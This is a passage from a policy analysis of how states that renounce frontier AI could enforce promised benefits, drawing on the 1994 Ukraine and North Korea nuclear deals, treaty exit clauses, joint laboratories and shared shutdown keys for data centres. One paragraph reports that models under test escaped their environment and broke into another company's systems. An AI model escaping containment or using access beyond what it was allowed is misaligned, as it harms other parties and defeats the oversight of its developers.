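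In Forethought's example of the United States and China, from the second section, each country has only 10 units of resources today. A provider that promised its rival 5,000 units could cover only 0.2% of that promise even by depositing everything it now owns.

But even a small deposit is worth something to a cautious state. In that example, a state with an even chance of winning had to think payment at least 54% likely before it signed, because a broken promise would leave it with 1 unit. If it would also receive a deposit of 1 unit after a default, the required probability falls to 50%. With a deposit of 10 units, it falls to 36%. These figures assume that the deposit survives, but a provider strong enough to seize nearly all future resources could probably seize the deposit too.

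Shares partly answer Forethought's objection, because a custodian can hold a legal claim today to any profits the developers make in 2040. If the developers' share prices rise tenfold, a deposit worth 30 becomes worth 300 without further contributions. The custodian would face the dilution and profit-shifting already described for AI dividends. It would also depend on the provider's law, because the developer keeps its share register and pays its dividends at home. If the provider's government ordered developers not to pay the custodian, the renouncing states would be in much the same position as Iran in Doha. Shares in today's leading developers also give no claim on rivals founded later.

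Bonds solve less of the problem. A bond issued by the provider's own government is another promise from the same provider. The government might hesitate to default if its own banks and pension funds held identical bonds, but it could still try to default only on the custodian's. Other countries' bonds avoid that risk. But ordinary bonds of either kind pay a fixed sum, so they wouldn't give the renouncing states a share of an AI boom. The provider could issue bonds whose payments rise with its tax revenue from AI, but its own officials would decide which revenue counted.

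The provider's shares and bonds may also lose value just when the state needs them. If they fell by 40% when the provider threatened to stop paying, a reserve worth 30 would drop to 18, less than two payments. A refill rule based on market value would require the provider to add another 12, but it would be least willing to do so then.

A mixed deposit would reduce this risk. Suppose the custodian holds 15 in gold or other countries' bonds and 15 in the developers' shares. If the shares become worthless, the other 15 still covers a year and a half of payments to the state. If the shares rise tenfold, the reserve is worth 165, as long as the provider's courts still recognise the custodian as their owner.

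## Ukraine and North Korea: two nuclear deals of 1994

In 1994 two states accepted benefits in return for giving up nuclear capabilities. Ukraine agreed to send every nuclear warhead on its territory to Russia. North Korea agreed to freeze the plants where it could make plutonium for bombs, but kept the plants, their staff and the used fuel. No custodian held the promised benefits, so each state depended on its remaining leverage.

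### What Ukraine had to give up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, meant for long-range strikes on the United States, and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones. This was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, according to *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat who helped negotiate the arsenal's removal. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster, that the country would not accept, produce or buy nuclear weapons, so the government bargained mainly over the terms for giving them up.

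Ukraine only partly controlled the weapons. The Russian and Ukrainian governments both said launching a missile required orders from the Russian rocket forces' headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president. But American officials believed Ukraine might have the technical ability to launch without Russia. In autumn 1993 they were surprised to learn that Ukrainian soldiers alone were guarding the stored warheads, though Russia had removed their firing devices.

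Soon after independence, missile force officers in Ukraine told the foreign and defence ministries what keeping the weapons would involve. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, which for many would end before 2000. They also needed new tritium as the gas decayed, and Ukraine had no test site to check that they still worked. The country would have had to spend billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while its economy was collapsing. Pifer suggests the government kept this review quiet because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

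*Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), which Pifer wrote for CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, adds that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have lost Western aid and loans, and that Russia might have gone to war over the weapons in 1994. Pifer has an interest in defending a deal he worked on, but the technical argument comes from Ukraine's own officers. It shows that Ukraine's leverage would have faded even if it had signed nothing, which was a good reason to agree to a deal early. It doesn't rule out that Ukraine could have kept a small force, since a Ukrainian factory had built some of the missiles.

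### Fuel, money and debt relief

Ukraine gave up its tactical weapons first and got nothing for them at the time. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the shipments in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the warheads. The shipments resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling, and were complete by early May.

In the later talks on strategic weapons, Ukraine also demanded payment for the uranium in the tactical weapons it had already handed over. Russia eventually agreed to write off energy debt, which the two governments later put at between 400 and 520 million dollars. President Boris Yeltsin made this promise in a private letter because Russia feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Ukraine was able to collect because it still held other weapons that Russia and the United States wanted.

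The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the main bargain in Moscow. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia while Russia delivered fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle the weapons.

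Russian and Ukrainian officials then agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. In April, after complaining that Russia had been slow, Ukraine confirmed that fuel was arriving. If 1,900 warheads left over 27 months, the average was about 70 a month, less than 4% of the total, so neither side could gain much by cheating in any one month. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the final shipments, but the two governments resolved it, and the last trains left on 31 May.

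| Benefit promised to Ukraine | Who promised it | When it fell due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Russia | alongside the warhead shipments | regular deliveries with brief delays |
| Debt relief | Russia | amount to be agreed within four months | agreement in February 1994, then a dispute that ended before the last shipment |
| Help with dismantling | United States | as the work proceeded | substantial aid; Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001 |
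| Respect for its borders | Russia, Britain and the United States | indefinitely | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |

The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) judges that the trade served Ukraine's interests well, since Ukraine exchanged deteriorating warheads for a decade of reactor fuel, debt relief and international standing. This assessment is fair for the first three rows.

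### Why "assurance" and not "guarantee"

Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders, not use force or economic coercion against it, and not use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. Only two of the six paragraphs call for action. In one, the three powers commit to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine faces aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". In the other, all four states agree to "consult" if a question arises about the commitments.

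American officials insisted on calling these promises assurances, not guarantees. To them, a guarantee implied a commitment to use military force, like the one the United States gives its NATO allies. An assurance only stated how each country would behave, without obliging the others to fight if one of them broke its promise. Ukrainian and Russian have one word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that it meant "assurance" in the English sense, and the other two delegations confirmed this.

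In 1993, Ukraine proposed a treaty on security guarantees. The United States refused because it did not want a document that needed Senate approval. Its negotiators instead mostly restated promises it had already made to every member of the European security conference and to every non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Western diplomats said they could hardly give Ukraine guarantees they had refused to Poland and Hungary, according to WISE's *NPT and East Europe*, a digest of press reports from 1994.

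Ukrainian officials asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. In a December 2026 interview with Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Pifer recalled the answer as "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne", an American army division, "but we said we will do things". The two sides never worked out what those things would be.

The word "guarantee" would not have removed all doubt either. NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5, lets each ally decide how to respond when another is attacked. A guarantee is more credible when the guarantor has troops in the country it protects or would clearly suffer if it stayed out.

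### The violations of 2014 and 2022

For almost twenty years Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum, even when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to dissuade it from signing an agreement with the European Union (Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014)). In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and fought in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, declined to attend a planned consultation in Paris, so even the duty to consult could not be enforced. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The duty to go to the Security Council would have helped little, because it covered only nuclear aggression and Russia has a veto there.

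CISAC's article argues that Britain and the United States did not break the memorandum, since they never promised to fight. The memorandum's text supports this. The article also points to well over 100 billion dollars in American military and financial aid over the three years to December 2024 as the kind of action that officials had promised in the 1990s. But Ukraine had no right to any particular amount, and each American government could set its own level of aid. Former president Bill Clinton took a broader view of the obligation in December 2026, writing that "Ukrainians kept their word" and had every right to expect the other signatories to keep theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026)).

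Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that he had trusted Yeltsin's friendly attitude and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. Pifer gave much the same explanation. If they are right about Yeltsin, Russia made the promise sincerely, and a later government with other aims broke it in 2014, almost 18 years after the last warhead left Ukraine.

Kuchma wants any new security agreement to set out "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". An AI treaty would need the same detail about what other states must do if the provider defaults. Detail alone wouldn't make them act, but the renouncing state would at least learn before signing whether any of them is willing to accept such a duty.

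### What North Korea agreed to

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. According to the Arms Control Association, it followed a tense standoff after the IAEA discovered that North Korea had been diverting used reactor fuel for a weapons programme. The agreement had five main steps:

1. North Korea would freeze a small working reactor, an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium and a larger unfinished reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It would also stop building a fourth facility, a reactor at Taechon.
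2. It would put the used fuel rods from the working reactor into monitored storage instead of extracting their plutonium.
3. The United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy, starting within three months and rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.
4. An international consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts.
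5. North Korea would accept full inspections once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and would eventually dismantle its old plants.

A summary by NTI, the organisation behind the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, gives the deadlines as October 1995 for the first 150,000 tonnes of oil and 2003 for the reactors. The United States also promised a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea or threaten to do so. The two governments planned to ease the American embargo and establish diplomatic relations.

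In *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But he could not control Congress, which had to approve American money, or the next president.

North Korea could therefore keep its plants for about nine years. The Congressional Research Service (2002) thought North Korea had probably already acquired enough plutonium for at least one weapon.

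### Late oil and unfinished reactors

In 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out the deal. KEDO often lacked money for oil. Shipments were irregular for the first three years, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The oil due by 21 October 1997 arrived in early December. The Arms Control Association blamed the delay on both KEDO's shortage of funds and North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing oil.

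By the end of July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tonnes of oil, at a cost of about 222 million dollars. This was roughly 93% of the 2.04 million or so it would have been owed by then on an even schedule. The yearly cost to the United States rose from about 30 million dollars in 1995 to more than 100 million. Because the agreement set the amount in tonnes, the donors, not North Korea, bore the cost of higher oil prices, and they had to find more money each year for a government that many in Congress distrusted.

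The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records more than 1,100 workers at the site and spending of over 745 million dollars, which came from South Korean and Japanese loans. The first reactor was due in 2003, but workers were still excavating and had not started on the main buildings. KEDO never finished either reactor.

The same agreement promised North Korea both oil and reactors, from many of the same donors. The oil came in small, countable shipments, so North Korea noticed quickly when one was late. The reactors were a single large benefit at the end of a long project, and the freeze had already lasted for years by the time their delay was undeniable. This suggests that frequent small deliveries are safer for a state that gives up a technology, although building a reactor is also much harder than buying oil.

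### The enrichment dispute and the collapse

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another way to make bomb material. North Korea later denied making the admission. On 14 November the United States and its allies suspended oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. Any later shipments would depend on North Korea's "concrete and credible actions to dismantle completely" the enrichment programme (Oil & Gas Journal's *US and allies suspend future fuel oil shipments to North Korea* (2002)).

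North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and began restarting Yongbyon. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events.

North Korea claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had given notice once before, in March 1993, and suspended that notice one day before the three months were up, so it argued that only one day remained. Other governments disputed this, but the dispute made little practical difference because nobody used the following three months to bring North Korea back. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test.

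The notice period also came too late to give useful warning, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors and decided to restart its plants. A notice period gives other states time to respond only if the withdrawing state must keep its program frozen and under inspection until the period ends. This also matters for the notice periods in proposed AI treaties.

### Who broke the deal?

The American case is that North Korea cheated first. The agreement required it to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to take steps to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both renounced uranium enrichment. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal for the State Department until 2000, as saying that American officials knew of the enrichment cheating from 1998. North Korea was therefore pursuing enrichment as a second route to a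 bomb while it was still receiving oil for closing the first route.

North Korea could answer that it kept Yongbyon frozen for eight years while the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and that it unfroze the plants only after the oil shipments stopped. It could also doubt that the Bush administration wanted the deal to survive. In January 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed "terminating the Agreed Framework" among the main elements of Bush's policy. Wit's account also supports North Korea's case, because it means that Washington kept sending oil for four years despite what it knew.

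The enrichment programme was probably the more serious breach, because it undermined the purpose of the agreement, while the late oil and reactors mostly reduced its value. But the two breaches may have reinforced each other. A state has a reason to develop a second option in secret if it fears it will never receive its reactors, and the donor has a reason to build slowly if it suspects cheating. Each government then sees the other's precaution as evidence of bad faith, even if both intended to comply at first.

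### What restart capacity achieved

North Korea's leverage faded much less than that of the renouncing state in the first section's example. The two larger reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them. But the small reactor still worked, and the stored rods still contained their plutonium. The closest AI equivalent would be sealed chips kept in the renouncing state, where inspectors would see a restart but could not prevent it. But chips age faster than plutonium, so the state would need the right to replace them.

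This capacity probably helped to keep the oil coming through eight years of mistrust. In *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, Manyin (2005) counted more than 1 billion dollars in American aid since 1995, about 40% of it energy aid through KEDO and the rest food. After the restart, Bush offered North Korea a written multilateral security assurance in October 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). But the oil shipments did not resume, and American aid fell to zero by 2006. North Korea's threat to restart could discourage a default, but carrying it out left both sides worse off and the region more dangerous.

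Cheating can also weaken a provider's reason to pay. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the provider pays 10 a year and would lose 100 from a successful restart. It now suspects that the state has a hidden programme that will do the same damage whether or not it keeps paying. If $p$ is the chance that a restart would succeed and $q$ the chance that the hidden programme exists, the payments protect the provider from an expected loss of

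$$100\,p\,(1-q).$$

On the simple year-by-year comparison, it stops paying once this falls below 10.

| Chance that a restart succeeds | Expected loss if there is no hidden programme | Suspicion at which the provider stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | above 80% |
| 25% | 25 | above 60% |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | above 20% |

A state that could easily restart its programme can keep its benefits even if the provider is fairly sure it is cheating, while a state with little capacity to restart may lose them on weak evidence. But people and equipment that could restart a declared programme could also run a secret one, so keeping them makes the provider more suspicious. A renouncing state would do best with capacity that inspectors can watch. Inspectors may find this harder with AI than at Yongbyon, because secret training runs are hard to detect.

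By this calculation, the United States should have kept sending the oil in 2002 unless it was nearly certain that enrichment would soon give North Korea a bomb anyway. The plutonium in the stored fuel rods was the quicker route to a bomb, and North Korea used plutonium in its first test. But the calculation leaves out one good reason for stopping the oil: rewarding a known cheat may encourage others to cheat.

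### How much two cases can show

In both deals, the benefits that arrived in regular instalments proved more reliable than promises about the distant future. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can take back fuel that a power station has already burned, while a promise to respect borders can be broken in any year. The stakes also differed greatly, since Russia gave up some uranium and uncollected debt to get the warheads, but had to give up any claim to Ukrainian territory to keep its later promise.

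Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received similar assurances in Budapest, but Russia has invaded neither. So the wording of the assurances can't explain why Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's aims in each country mattered more, and a renouncing state cannot know what a provider's aims will be twenty years later.

The cases also don't prove that Ukraine would have been safer with North Korea's approach. North Korea was an isolated dictatorship, willing to accept sanctions and hunger to keep its programme, while Ukraine wanted trade, loans and close relations with the West. Few states could follow North Korea's course or would want its results.

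Too few states have given up nuclear weapons for reliable statistics, but civil wars provide more cases of a similar problem. A rebel army that disarms under a peace agreement can no longer force the government to honour the rest of it. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) found that negotiations ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Civil war negotiations usually failed unless an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, in which case they always succeeded, whatever the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity.

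Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), adds that the parties need guaranteed shares of power in the first government after the war. This suggests that states that give up frontier AI should have a say in running whatever body controls the technology, as well as outside protection while they close their programmes.

These findings don't prove that enforcement causes peace, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also draws on that region's peace settlements to question whether forceful guarantees are necessary. Still, Walter's results fit the two deals of 1994 fairly well. Inspectors watched North Korea's frozen plants and Ukrainians monitored the dismantling of their warheads, but no outside power had agreed to enforce what Russia or the United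 States had promised in return.

It would be hard to find such an enforcer for an AI treaty. In a civil war, the outside power is usually much stronger than either side. A provider with the only advanced AI might be stronger than every state that could be asked to enforce its promises, and those states might be unwilling to confront it, just as no country was willing to fight Russia over Crimea. Enforcement would be more realistic if several states kept advanced AI, or if the other members could still withhold something the provider needed.

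## Exit rights and shared control in proposed AI agreements

If no outside power will enforce a provider's promises, a state that gives up frontier AI may want the right to leave the agreement and build it again. That right deters the provider from cheating only if the state could restart before the provider's lead became too large to close. A provider that expects to have such a lead in three years has little to fear from a state that would need five to catch up. Some recent proposals would instead give states a share of control over advanced AI from the start, so less would depend on later payments.

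### Notice periods, old and proposed

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke reviewed the exit rules of treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of these rules ends a treaty once the parties reach a stated goal. The rules deal mostly with states that want to leave early, usually requiring them to give notice.

| Treaty | Notice before leaving | Who has used the clause |
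|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | nobody |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan |

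Finke proposes that an agreement to limit the computing power used in AI training should run for five years. During that time a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they would extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier on four months' notice. About seven in ten notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer than four months.

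The four months come from the time it takes to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take 12 months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building. Members would need to be free to respond before it caught up. If there were no such country, he would leave out the exit clause.

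The clause therefore protects members against an outsider, but it would do much less for a state whose benefits had stopped. Members of this agreement keep their chips and could start a larger training run the day their notice expired, whereas a renouncing state that had closed its programme would only be able to start building that day.

A renouncing state might also struggle to justify leaving. Arms control treaties typically apply the same "extraordinary events" test as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments could argue that a missed dividend doesn't meet it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. But a renouncing state promises every member that it will not build frontier AI, so suspending the treaty with the provider alone may not free it to resume development.

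An AI treaty should explicitly let a state leave immediately if the provider fails to deliver the promised benefits. Otherwise the cheated state would still have to forgo frontier AI during the notice period, while the provider got further ahead.

### From a missed payment to a competitive model

Building frontier AI from nothing is slow and expensive. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a coalition of allied democracies (Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) could build frontier models for about 500 billion dollars over four years. Together they could afford it, but he doubted that any treasury would pay for such a speculative project. He also expected the cost to rise by around 100 billion dollars for every six months of delay.

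A state that had kept some capacity to restart could move faster. The hypothetical timelines below assume that a panel takes two months to confirm that the provider has defaulted. The notice period and building times come from Finke, the last row uses Leicht's four years, and the other training times are assumptions.

| What the state has kept | Confirming the default | Notice | Building | Training and testing | Total | Chance of being in time |
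|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| staff and sealed chips in a working data centre, with notice waived | 2 months | none | none | 6 months | 8 months | 63% |
| staff, stored chips and a prepared site | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 16 months | 40% |
| some staff but no site | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 12 months | 30 months | 18% |
| nothing, so a coalition starts afresh | 2 months | 4 months | 48 months, including training | (included) | 54 months | 4% |

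The last column assumes that a rival model would certainly hurt the provider if it were ready immediately, and that the chance of it arriving in time halves with each year of delay. With the stakes from the worked example in the first section, that chance has to stay above 10%, so the whole process can take up to about 40 months. Only the last case takes longer. If the yearly payment has grown to 50, the limit is 12 months, and only the state with sealed chips in a working data centre can meet it.

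A state could save a few months by putting up buildings and power lines during the notice period and installing chips afterwards, but it may not be able to buy the chips. Leicht's project would need roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and it would probably also need American AI systems to write much of its code, at least at first. He told Reed that the United States could withhold the chips and the AI systems, or retaliate with tariffs or by cutting back intelligence sharing.

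If the United States stopped providing the benefits it had promised, a state that left the agreement would face the same difficulty, because the United States would control much of what the state needed to rebuild its frontier AI. To prepare for this, the state would have to store chips and a downloadable coding model before it signed.

If Leicht's cost figure kept rising at the same rate, a coalition that restarted after five years would need 1.5 trillion dollars. The cost would probably rise much more slowly under an agreement that also stopped the leading countries.

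### What the MIRI draft gives and takes away

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement of that kind. It would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The ban would apply to the United States and China as well, so no provider could lawfully pull ahead by training larger models. A renouncing state's position would then weaken more slowly than in the worked example.

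The draft's main inducement is access to AI chips, which members may own and use under inspection and non-members normally cannot buy. It contains no promise of dividends. A member may use a model trained by another member only if the owner agrees. The agreement's Executive Council can make a member give up chips, even those in its own data centres, if it finds a violation.

That council would at first consist of only the United States and China, which could amend the agreement by consensus. Other members could recommend changes but not block them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives its council 15 seats and lets any member state block an amendment to the main text. This is much safer for a renouncing state, because the great powers could not change the main text without its consent after it had given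 up its programme.

The withdrawal article is nearly the same in both versions. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, again only because of extraordinary events. During that year it must either move its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place abroad that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. A cluster is large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. A state with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned threshold.

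If the state then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them. The council could also cap AI chip production so that no state could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

Scher and colleagues chose these barriers because they fear that one country's departure could start a new race. But under their rules, a state can leave only by giving up the means to restart AI development, so its right to exit gives it almost no leverage if the promised benefits don't arrive.

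### Why restart capacity endangers a halt

A state that can quickly restart AI development after a missed payment can also do so for a bad reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may give other countries little time to react if one decides to race for superintelligence. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would make a halt safer, but a state that had given up frontier AI could no longer use the threat of restarting to make others keep their promises.

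The danger grows with the number of states that keep this capacity. Suppose 20 states keep it, and each has a 1% chance per year of using it for a secret or reckless project. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18% a year. With five states, it is about 5%.

The threat to restart is also less believable when the technology is very dangerous. A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone is unlikely to build it over a late payment, and the provider knows this. The government could more credibly threaten to build models about as capable as those the provider already sells, which would take customers from the provider without adding much danger.

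Several states could also divide the restart capacity between them. One might store the chips, another employ the engineers and a third maintain the site. Any restart would then need the help of all three governments. This would make a secret restart harder, but the provider could also prevent a justified one by continuing to provide benefits to just one of the three.

Leicht's preferred strategy avoids this danger because it gives countries leverage over the provider that doesn't depend on building AI. He wants countries such as Japan and South Korea to become essential suppliers of components and advanced manufacturing to the American AI industry. He concedes that the United States would have a reason to move this production home.

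### Why elites gave away the vote

A renouncing state could also ask for a say in how the provider runs advanced AI. A well-known argument about democracy suggests that such a say may be worth more than a promised share of the proceeds. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them.

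Their answer was that elites feared revolution only some of the time. During a crisis, elites could offer to share their wealth, but the poor had little reason to expect them to keep sharing it once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor power over future taxes, so they no longer had to rely on the elite's promise.

Promises can be enough, however, if the threat of revolt returns often enough. Suppose the elite hands over 10 in a year of unrest and nothing in a quiet year, and the poor will revolt unless they expect at least 4 a year on average. If unrest comes every second year, they receive 5 on average and accept the promise. If it comes every fifth year, they receive only 2, so they reject the promise and insist on the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson used this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

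Acemoglu and Robinson's logic implies that a state giving up frontier AI should ask for power before it signs, while it still has leverage. A country that makes equipment every chip factory needs could more safely accept promised payments, because it can threaten the provider again next year. States without such lasting leverage therefore most need a vote, but they also have the least to offer in exchange for one.

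Historians and economists disagree about why elites extended the vote. Lizzeri and Persico argued in 2004 that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to provide public services instead of patronage. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a new voter in Victorian Britain gained influence over a state that could collect taxes, whereas an international body may have no such power. Developing countries had votes in the seabed system and still lost most of its financial terms, since they could not mine without the industrial states. Votes over AI would be worth little unless states cast them in a body that controlled the chips and models.

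### Joint laboratories

*Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A country with access can use a frontier model, but it has no say in how the developer trains and tests the model or how fast the developer moves on to the next one. The paper appeared after the June suspension and after a July incident in which models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Wider access would not have prevented the escape.

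In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier proposed that the two leading powers develop AI together. They note that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could end a race by giving its rival each new model. But they don't think such a promise would be credible, because the leader could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

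Under their plan, the United States and China would merge two top laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their government AI funding into the new one. It would produce a single base model and adapt it separately for each country. The countries would divide the computing power for running models about equally, because a country would gain little from sharing a model if its rival could run 10,000 times as many copies.

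Researchers from both countries would see what the laboratory was building, so neither government could easily use it to cheat. But the plan works only while the joint laboratory is the best in the world. Each government would still have to trust that the other wasn't secretly running a better one, perhaps with ideas its researchers had brought home. The split of computing power would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips.

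The joint laboratory would suit two countries that could each continue alone if it failed. Other states would gain no control from it, and could no longer play the two providers off against each other because the providers would be working together.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to form a partnership that pools chips, energy, researchers and data to build its own frontier models. Members would always have access to these models and would decide together how to develop them. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so the partnership might not need one enormous site. But nobody has yet demonstrated the newest of these techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe has only about a tenth as much working AI computing power as the United States, and pooling it would not increase the total.

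The partnership would itself be a frontier programme, so its members would have to close it under most of the bargains considered here. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on methods of spreading training across many sites, because these methods would make secret projects harder to detect. The partnership may therefore be most useful in negotiations, where its members could offer to merge it into an international laboratory in return for seats on the board.

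### Keys to the data centres

Joint authority over the provider's chips would give renouncing states leverage without letting them build dangerous AI themselves. Scher and colleagues mention several forms of it, although their draft agreement doesn't require any of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Manufacturers could fit chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Governments could place important facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

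These devices were meant to discourage states from withdrawing from a halt, but they could also enforce a dividend. If the states that gave up frontier AI held some of the keys, they could switch off part of the provider's computing power when it stopped paying, even if they had not employed an AI engineer for ten years.

How well shared control works depends heavily on how many keyholders must agree to a shutdown. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10% chance in any year of wanting a shutdown for no good reason.

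| Keyholders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Governments the provider must win over to prevent any shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 41% | five |
| any three | 0.9% | three |
| all five | 0.001% | one |

No provider would accept a 41% chance, but if all five keyholders had to agree, the provider could protect itself by buying off one government. Requiring three of the five looks like a sensible compromise. A permanent shutdown would be too harsh for a late payment, so the keys should also allow milder penalties, such as slowing some of the chips for a month.

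Chips with sufficiently secure locks don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state. Until then, joint authority would depend on foreign inspectors with access to the power supply, and the provider's soldiers could remove those inspectors. Even with secure locks, a provider could secretly build more chips without them, so the agreement would also have to require monitoring of chip factories.

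### Forethought's enforcement devices

Forethought suggests several ways for two great powers to enforce a deal on sharing future resources, and thinks they might work best in combination. Some already exist in a basic form, while others depend on AI systems far more trustworthy than today's.

Under balanced growth, both powers would expand at the same pace and answer small violations with small retaliation. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspectors for similar monitoring, so some of the tools exist, although New START, the latest such treaty between the United States and Russia, has expired.

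The greatest danger is that one power could grow too fast for inspections to catch it. Suppose two equal powers agree to grow by 10% a year and one secretly grows by 50%. The cheating power would need about three and a half years to become three times as strong as the other, which leaves time for several yearly inspections. If advanced AI let it double its strength every month, it would need less than two months. The method would also do little for a state that has closed its programme, because its strength is no longer growing. Such a state would need something like the steady transfers of knowledge in Stafford and Trager's model.

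Staged renegotiation is common in diplomacy. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would become. An AI deal could similarly cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years. But whichever side was stronger at the end of that period would get better terms, and both might start racing as the date approached. Finke's five-year limit has the same drawback. A state that gives up frontier AI could protect itself by requiring that the old payments continue until both sides have accepted new ones.

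Under automated self-commitment, each power would hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish a violation even if that power's leaders no longer wanted to. The systems could retaliate against the other side, or damage their own side if it broke the deal. Nobody has built such a system to enforce a treaty. Forethought compares the idea to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation, but imagines a much less crude system that could also respond to small violations.

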